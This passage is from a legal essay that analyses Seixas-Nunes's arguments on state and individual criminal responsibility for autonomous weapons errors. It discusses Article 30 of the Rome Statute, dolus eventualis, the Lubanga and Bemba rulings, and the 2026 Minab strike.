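Seixas-Nunes relies on two further duties, which apply before any attack. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. He reads "ensure" as requiring active steps. States must train their commanders in the law, whatever technology they use. He also cites Marco Longobardo, who argues that military programmers must be experts in these systems and that the quality of training may count in judging whether a state took proper precautions.

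Scholars disagree about how much "ensure respect" adds, mostly over what a state must do when other states break the rules. The Italian lawyer Carlo Focarelli, whom Seixas-Nunes also cites, asked in the title of a 2010 article whether the provision was a "soap bubble". Pacholska regards the duty as firmly established for a state's own forces, which is the part of the duty that matters for the bus.

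The second duty, in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an AWS, reviewers would need to know what the network can recognise and in what surroundings, so the review depends heavily on test results. The weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the outcome. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

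This secrecy gives some support to a warning he made before the book appeared. Seixas-Nunes (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Procedural Accountability Gap*, wrote that states "tend to fall silent about their obligations in matters of weaponry". He feared an "accountability trap", in which nobody takes the reality of AWS seriously and violations go unanswered. The warning is compatible with his claim that the law has no responsibility gap, but it makes that claim much less reassuring, because a state can be legally responsible without ever having to answer for a violation in practice.

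The two duties also cover less than he needs. If the army skipped its review or sent untrained officers to operate the weapon, it broke the law before the bus came into view. But these are duties to take proper care, and a pure error is by definition one that occurs even though everyone took proper care. To hold the state responsible for a pure error, he needs a rule that the attack itself broke.

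### Telling an error from an accident

If nobody can see how a network produced its result, it may be hard to show whether the bus was destroyed because of an error or because somebody was careless. Seixas-Nunes proposes that these systems include "factual algorithms" to report the fundamental facts the system used to select a target.

Such a record might show that the weapon labelled the bus a rocket launcher with 93% confidence and then steered accurately, which would rule out the jammed fin. It would not show whether the developers had trained the network on too few pictures of buses, or whether a competent team would have noticed. The army and its contractors hold that evidence, in test reports and emails, so secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the network's opacity.

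The boundary also depends on how much care the law expects. If another week of testing with loaded buses would have exposed the flaw, a court could treat the failure to do that testing as a fault, even if it considered the attack itself an accident. As the required standard of testing rises, fewer failures count as pure errors.

Real failures often have several causes. In the same chapter, Seixas-Nunes discusses the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The false readings look like a malfunction, but Boeing had designed the software to act on a single sensor, which looks like an accident in his sense.

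The distinction matters less for compensation than for criminal trials. If the careless programmer belongs to the armed forces, his conduct is the state's conduct. The passengers' families would not need to prove which person or process failed, only that the attack broke a rule binding on the state. A private contractor's mistake would be harder to attribute to the state, but the army's decision to buy and use the product would still count as the state's conduct.

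### Does an honest mistake break the law?

Some lawyers think a state breaks the rule of distinction whenever its forces attack civilians, whatever those forces believed. Others think "directing" an attack against civilians implies some intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the rule. State responsibility generally requires no guilty mind, but on the second view a breach of this rule partly depends on one.

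Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property, but found too little evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described distinction as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. States often compensate victims of mistaken attacks without admitting liability. Pacholska does not accept this as evidence that such mistakes are lawful, as some scholars do, because states pay for obvious violations in the same way.

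Pacholska tests the rule on villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a military base. The base's defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and he authorises fire. If nothing more was feasible, she thinks it defensible to say that nobody broke the law, whether the false information came from software or from the sentries. In the other version, the system fires without any confirmation, and the state has broken both the duty to take precautions and the rule of distinction because its forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

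The bus is closer to the second version, since no person checked the target. That helps Seixas-Nunes hold the state responsible, but it also makes his category of errors harder to defend. If the army was wrong to launch a weapon whose targets nobody could verify, the harm seems to come from human fault in its use, which would make it an accident. If launching it was reasonable, the attack may have been an honest mistake and not a breach. Either way, there is no pure error for which the state is responsible.

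Seixas-Nunes could avoid this problem by adopting the stricter reading of distinction, under which any attack on civilians is a breach. He could also separate an institution's failure from an individual's. An army can fail to verify its targets because of how hundreds of people wrote requirements, ran tests and set time limits, even if none of them was seriously at fault. The second option fits better with existing cases and with his emphasis on states' duties before deployment, but he would then have to stop describing errors as events with no human behaviour behind them.

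### Who would bring the claim?

Even a clear breach brings no remedy unless someone can pursue a claim. Normally the passengers' own state would have to claim on their behalf, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The families could sue in their own courts, but in 2012 the ICJ upheld Germany's immunity from Italian lawsuits over Nazi war crimes. If the army had killed its own citizens in a civil war, there might be no foreign government with a reason to act. *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* notes that armed conflicts have persistently left individuals with little or no remedy. Pacholska calls the Eritrea-Ethiopia commission's mandate to decide state responsibility for violations of IHL "exceedingly rare".

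The claim over Iran Air Flight 655, which Seixas-Nunes also discusses, was comparatively successful. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice the following year. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the mistake was unlawful. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

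Crootof proposes to fill the gap with "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which states would be responsible even if no individual had committed a crime. She models them on tort law, the part of domestic law under which people compensate those they injure. She compares the situation with the Industrial Revolution, when dangerous machines encouraged the development of modern tort law. Both she and Seixas-Nunes look to the state when no individual is criminally liable, but he finds "ample grounds" for state responsibility in existing law, while she wants a new regime alongside criminal law. The name of Diego Mauri's "Killer Pays" proposal recalls the environmental principle that the polluter pays.

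The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects is a precedent for liability without fault. It makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AWS would avoid the argument about honest mistakes and the search for a culpable programmer. It would be harder to negotiate, though, because armies expect to use these weapons constantly, while satellites seldom hit anyone. It would also have to specify which civilian deaths count, since the law of war tolerates some, and it would still need a tribunal that states agreed to obey.

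### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) cites public reporting that within about a day American forces had used AI-enabled systems to help find and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials are cited and the strike is blamed on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

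Software's role in the strike is disputed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

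Seixas-Nunes's book predates the strike by four years. On the known facts, the strike did not involve an AWS as he defines it, because people approved the targets in Iran. His three causes can still help sort the allegations. If officers failed to update a target list or ignored a warning, the deaths would count as an accident in his sense. If the software misread good data and a careful officer could not have noticed, the deaths would look more like an error. Over-reliance on AI would probably also be an accident, because people rely on the software and commanders decide how much time they have to check it.

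The classification matters less for state responsibility. If American forces carried out the strike, their conduct is attributable to the United States whether the bad information came from a person or a program. The harder issue is whether they did everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target. Pacholska cites the American investigation of the 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as an example of how an unintended attack on civilians that results from inadequate precautions violates the rules on both precaution and distinction. If the reports of ignored warnings at Minab are right, it would be very difficult to call the mistake reasonable.

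A claim would face greater obstacles than the one over Flight 655. Iran based that case partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States, which let either country take disputes over the treaty to the International Court of Justice. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2018. Iran would now need another basis for jurisdiction or would have to persuade the United States to consent.

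## Can commanders, designers or programmers be punished?

Only individuals can be imprisoned, though a state can pay compensation. Seixas-Nunes would not punish anyone for a pure error, but he wants criminal courts to convict designers and programmers who foresaw that a weapon might cause a violation and released it anyway. Whether the International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict them depends on the mental state required for conviction.

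### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court may convict a person only if they acted "with intent and knowledge", unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Criminal lawyers rank mental states by how much a person wants a result and how sure they are that it will follow. Suppose a programmer releases software for a weapon that then destroys a civilian bus. She had direct intent if she wanted to kill the passengers. She had oblique intention if she only wanted to cut the enemy's supplies, but knew that civilians would almost inevitably die because she had set the weapon to destroy every large vehicle on a road that buses used all day. She had *dolus eventualis* if she thought the weapon might hit a bus, reconciled herself to that and released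 the software.

Recklessness, the closest concept in English and American law, means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. Judges often treat it as equivalent to *dolus eventualis*, though a reckless person need not have inwardly accepted the bad result. A programmer is negligent if they never thought about buses when a careful programmer would have.

Article 30 clearly covers direct intent and oblique intention, and it clearly leaves out negligence. Seixas-Nunes is concerned with *dolus eventualis*.

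### The case for an amendment

In his *Nação e Defesa* article, Seixas-Nunes imagines an operator who realises that a system might produce a criminal outcome and deploys it anyway. Under Article 30 this operator cannot be punished, because he was not certain that a crime would follow. Seixas-Nunes finds this unacceptable, especially for AWS, because much of the judgement about when to fire moves to the people who program the mission. Commanders cannot realistically be experts in neural networks, so he wants the experts to answer for the risks they knowingly take.

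He also makes these people responsible for encoding the rules of engagement, so they must understand the battlefield as well as the software. His comparison with the Horizon and Robodebt scandals only partly fits this criminal-law argument. A programmer who unknowingly writes a bug is at most negligent. The cases come closer to *dolus eventualis* later, when officials kept relying on the systems after people had complained about false results.

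He therefore proposes that states amend the Rome Statute to include *dolus eventualis*. He argues that leaving it out would eventually mean "a decriminalisation of IHL". That is too strong, since the ICC's general rule also doesn't cover an artillery officer who merely accepts a risk of hitting civilians. He has identified an old limit of the statute that may matter more with AWS.

### What the judges decided in Lubanga and Bemba

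Seixas-Nunes contradicts himself about whether the ICC already accepts *dolus eventualis*. He writes that the trial and appeals judges in the Thomas Lubanga case "embraced" a ruling that accepted it, but a few sentences later he writes that they embraced a ruling that rejected it.

Lubanga led a Congolese militia, and the court convicted him in 2012 of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. When a pre-trial chamber decided whether the charges could go ahead, it ruled that Article 30 includes *dolus eventualis*. The ruling came in January 2007, as *Dolus Eventualis and the Rome Statute without it?* records, though Seixas-Nunes dates it to 2009.

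A different pre-trial chamber took the opposite view in June 2009, in the case of another Congolese leader, Jean-Pierre Bemba. In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the judges read "will occur" to mean that the consequence is a "virtual certainty", barring some unexpected intervention. They reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include *dolus eventualis*. The negotiating record supported this reading. A 1996 draft had a paragraph on recklessness and a note that *dolus eventualis* needed further thought. Later drafts did not mention *dolus eventualis*, and a working group at the Rome conference deleted the paragraph on recklessness.

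The trial judges in Lubanga agreed with the Bemba decision. The ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012) holds that the words "will occur" exclude *dolus eventualis*. The majority also discussed the accused's awareness of a "risk", which may have caused some of the confusion, but added that "a low risk will not be sufficient". On appeal, the ICC (2014) confirmed that the standard is virtual certainty and said the trial judges should have avoided the word "risk". The court kept to the strict reading in its 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), which considers the rule increasingly unsuited to autonomous operations.

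The Lubanga trial judges rejected *dolus eventualis* in 2012, yet Seixas-Nunes wrote on his publisher's blog in July 2022 that the case had "opened the door" to it. He repeated the claim in 2024. The mistake does not weaken his proposal for an amendment, which would be unnecessary if the court already accepted *dolus eventualis*. But the judges' rejection means that prosecutors cannot use the concept against programmers under the present Article 30.

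Badar quotes the German scholar Kai Ambos, who objected that the Bemba judges' notion of *dolus eventualis* "is by no means the only one". Ambos thinks Article 30 might include versions that require awareness or certainty of the consequence. Those versions would hardly help Seixas-Nunes's argument, because the programmer he describes is aware of the consequence only as a possibility.

### Two kinds of scapegoat

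In his 2024 chapter "Scapegoats!", Seixas-Nunes returned to the problem and described two easy ways of assigning blame when an AWS does something unlawful. One is to hold the commander liable for everything that happens on the battlefield. The other is to say that the machine did it, so nobody is liable.

James Kraska, an American scholar of the law of war, defends the first approach. He accepts that it may seem unfair to hold commanders liable for incidents beyond their immediate control, but says that armed forces routinely do so. Seixas-Nunes is not convinced, because a commander may have neither the information nor the time to call off an AWS that has begun an unlawful attack. He cites Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who argue that a commander lacks effective control if the system pursues a goal outside the limits of the command.

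He still expects commanders to know their weapons. Kraska would require them to understand what an AWS can do in a given environment, but not how it works inside. Seixas-Nunes wants somewhat more, and suggests that the legal review of a new weapon should also teach commanders its strengths and weaknesses. He cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which thought that "utterly inexperienced" Eritrean programmers and pilots might have loaded the same inaccurate targeting data into two aircraft computers for air raids on 5 June 1998. Seixas-Nunes describes this as inexperience with AWS, which is wrong because the planes had pilots, but it is still a good example of bad data leading to an unlawful attack.

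In an article summarised by the Asser Institute, Marta Bo asks whether a commander who watches an AWS turn towards a bus and does nothing commits a war crime. The answer may depend on which treaty a court applies. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that a person can seemingly commit a crime by omission only if the crime consists in causing a result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks that way, since someone must die or suffer serious injury. The Rome Statute punishes directing the attack, whether or not it hits anyone. A national court applying the Protocol might therefore convict the passive commander when the ICC could not.

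Seixas-Nunes also rejects blaming the machine, which he thinks would quietly remove a class of war crimes from the law. Kevin Jon Heller replies that war already has accountability gaps and that AWS would merely add another. Seixas-Nunes answers that the relationship between an AWS and its operator is unlike any earlier one, so existing gaps don't justify a new one. Bo also disputes Heller's premise and denies that mistakes in war must always leave such gaps.

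### The programmer as commander

Seixas-Nunes would add designers and programmers to the chain of liability. His proposal covers a programmer whom a commander has entrusted with preparing a system for a mission. If the programmer foresees that the system may violate IHL and is willing to take that risk, and the violation then happens, he argues that the programmer has broken the duty of constant care and should be criminally liable.

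He offers two legal routes to this result: *dolus eventualis*, and treating the programmer as a "de facto" commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. For the second, he argues that anyone who has authority over the technology and knows how it works can belong to the chain of command.

Article 28 is a poor basis for holding programmers responsible. It makes commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control, if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. It applies only when subordinates commit crimes, but a programmer's weapon is not a subordinate, and Seixas-Nunes himself insists that it is not an agent at all. The programmer also usually cannot prevent what the weapon does once it has stopped communicating. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which Seixas-Nunes rejects for these cases. He largely accepts Crootof's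 warning that if negligence were enough, "every commander would be a war criminal".

*Dolus eventualis* suits Seixas-Nunes's purpose better because it makes people liable if they knew of the danger and went ahead, but not if they could not have known. He cites a 1938 League of Nations resolution against bombing civilians from the air "through negligence" as a sign that new weapons invite stricter liability. States never turned that wording into binding law.

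Many of the people Seixas-Nunes has in mind work for private companies that supply several governments. He argues that each AWS will need rules of engagement programmed for its particular mission, so whoever does that work should still count as part of the military. That is reasonable for a technician who loads target profiles at an air base, but much less so for an engineer who trained a general vehicle recogniser three years earlier and sold it to six armies.

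### A 2% risk

Whether a programmer can be punished depends heavily on which mental state the law requires, as an invented example shows. Suppose tests of an AWS show a 2% chance of a wrongful strike in each engagement, and the army plans 50 engagements. If the engagements are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. After 228 engagements it passes 99%. These figures are only rough, because real failures would probably cluster, since every copy of the network has the same weaknesses. The lead programmer knows these risks and releases the software anyway.

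She does not want any wrongful strike, so she lacks direct intent. She is also far from virtually certain that a single engagement will result in one. Even at 64%, a wrongful strike is only more likely than not, so the ICC would have to acquit her.

With 228 engagements the answer is less obvious. In Lubanga's case, the ICC's appeals judges asked whether carrying out a whole plan, to build an army in a war-torn district, was virtually certain to lead to the crimes. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a long enough campaign with this weapon makes a wrongful strike virtually certain. I doubt this would succeed, because Lubanga's men knowingly recruited children, whereas nobody in the example decides to attack civilians. The argument would also be too broad, since every general who plans a long air campaign can be practically certain that some bomb will hit the wrong building.

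If *dolus eventualis* were enough, the programmer's liability would depend on what she thought about the 2%. The pre-trial judges in *Lubanga* said that a court may infer that a person accepted the result if they went ahead despite a substantial risk. If the risk was low, the person must have "clearly or expressly accepted" the result. The programmer would probably be convicted if she had written in an email, "we'll lose a few buses, ship it". If she had spent a year reducing the figure from 10% and had advised the army to use the weapon only where there was no civilian traffic, it would be hard to say that she had reconciled herself to the deaths.

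Nobody has settled whether 2% is low or substantial, or whether a court should count one engagement or all 50. Seixas-Nunes admits that lawyers are still debating how to measure such risks. Under American law, recklessness also depends on whether the risk was justifiable, so it would matter whether soldiers on the same mission would make mistakes 1% or 10% of the time.

### If everyone knows the risk

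The main difficulty with his scheme is that he treats errors as faultless, although anyone who has read his work knows that an AWS may attack civilians for reasons nobody can foresee in detail. Anyone who knows this and still launches one has foreseen the possibility and acted anyway. On a broad reading of *dolus eventualis*, the programmer, the commander and perhaps the defence minister would be guilty whenever an error later occurred, so very few errors would be faultless.

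Seixas-Nunes needs a narrower reading, and "Scapegoats!" begins to offer one. He grants that accepting a risk is not in itself unlawful under IHL, and he expects programmers to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A court could require that the accused knew of a specific danger, for instance that the network confuses loaded buses with rocket launchers, and failed to fix it or to keep the weapon away from buses. Knowing that software sometimes fails would not be enough. Faultless errors would then be those caused by weaknesses that nobody had discovered despite proper testing.

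I think this is the best version of his view, but if only known dangers lead to prison, a company has a reason not to look for them. A developer who never tests the network on loaded buses does not know that it fails, and is at worst negligent. *Dolus eventualis* alone would therefore favour developers who test less, although a court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and states could make the tests compulsory.

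### What can a programmer control?

A programmer with a guilty mind can be punished only if they also caused the crime. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) examines this causation requirement by comparing autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the case against Uber. Bo sees this as typical of a tendency to blame users, an observation similar to Seixas-Nunes's complaint about commanders.

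Bo sorts risks by whether a programmer could understand and foresee them, and whether preventing them was part of the programmer's job. A badly designed algorithm for identifying targets would generally meet both conditions. Labelling errors that someone else made in the training data might not. If the enemy jams the signal or disguises a target, the answer depends on whether the programmer could have foreseen the trick and protected the system against it. Enemies may also change their tactics so much that the battlefield no longer resembles the training data, and she thinks the resulting failures may not be the fault of anyone on the programming team.

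She requires that the harm was foreseeable, as well as that it would not have happened without the programmer's work, since the latter is true of almost everybody involved. She also limits each person's liability to the risks that belong to their function. This adds some of the detail missing from Seixas-Nunes's account, and makes his class of potential defendants smaller than phrases like "designers and programmers" suggest.

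A further objection is that code may be written long before the weapon is fired. The Rome Statute requires a war crime to be connected with an armed conflict, and a programmer may have finished work before the war began. Bo replies that programmers may write or update software during a conflict, and that their control can continue through the effects of their earlier decisions. The reply is strongest for updates, because the programmer may know which war the weapon is being used in and what has already gone wrong.

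Convicting anyone is harder when the work is divided. One person may know the 2% figure, another may have written the faulty code, and a third may have approved the release without reading the test report. None of them has both the knowledge and the control required for a conviction. Prosecutors could charge some of them with assisting a crime, a possibility Bo leaves aside in her chapter. But the Rome Statute requires an assistant to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and amending Article 30 alone would not change that requirement.

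### Attacking civilians

The most likely charge would be the war crime of "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", so some lawyers ask whether "intentionally" in this crime could include taking a known risk. Bo argues for this interpretation in another paper. It would achieve part of what Seixas-Nunes wants without an amendment, but judges would have to depart from their practice of reading the statute strictly in favour of the accused.

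Bo doubts that even this would lead to many convictions. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication* notice about the article, she finds that *dolus eventualis* could still be insufficient in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people perceive risks and make decisions. An operator who trusts a recommendation on a screen may never consider that it could be wrong. Programmers seem easier to convict in this respect, since they have months to think and can see test results, so her doubt weakens Seixas-Nunes's proposal less than it would a similar one aimed at operators.

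### Would states agree?

Seixas-Nunes ends his 2022 article by asking whether the international community would ever adopt his amendment. There are good reasons to doubt it. Governments considered recklessness in the 1990s and took it out of the draft statute. Article 30 applies to nearly every crime in the statute, so changing it would expose pilots and gunners to prosecution as well as programmers. The amendment would take effect only after seven-eighths of the member states had ratified it, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members.

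A narrower change might stand a better chance. States could leave Article 30 unchanged and write a lower standard into one new crime about autonomous weapons. They have already done something similar for child soldiers, where the official definition of the crime requires only that the accused "knew or should have known" a recruit's age.

National courts are another possibility, and Seixas-Nunes points out that the ICC steps in only when states are unwilling or unable to prosecute. Some of the law they would need already exists. Bo notes that *dolus eventualis* is enough for manslaughter in Germany, and that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks under Additional Protocol I. But a government would have to prosecute its own engineers for a weapon it had ordered, approved and used. Seixas-Nunes's example of national action is from NATO's 1999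 bombing of Yugoslavia. After faulty databases led to civilian targets being misidentified, the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers.
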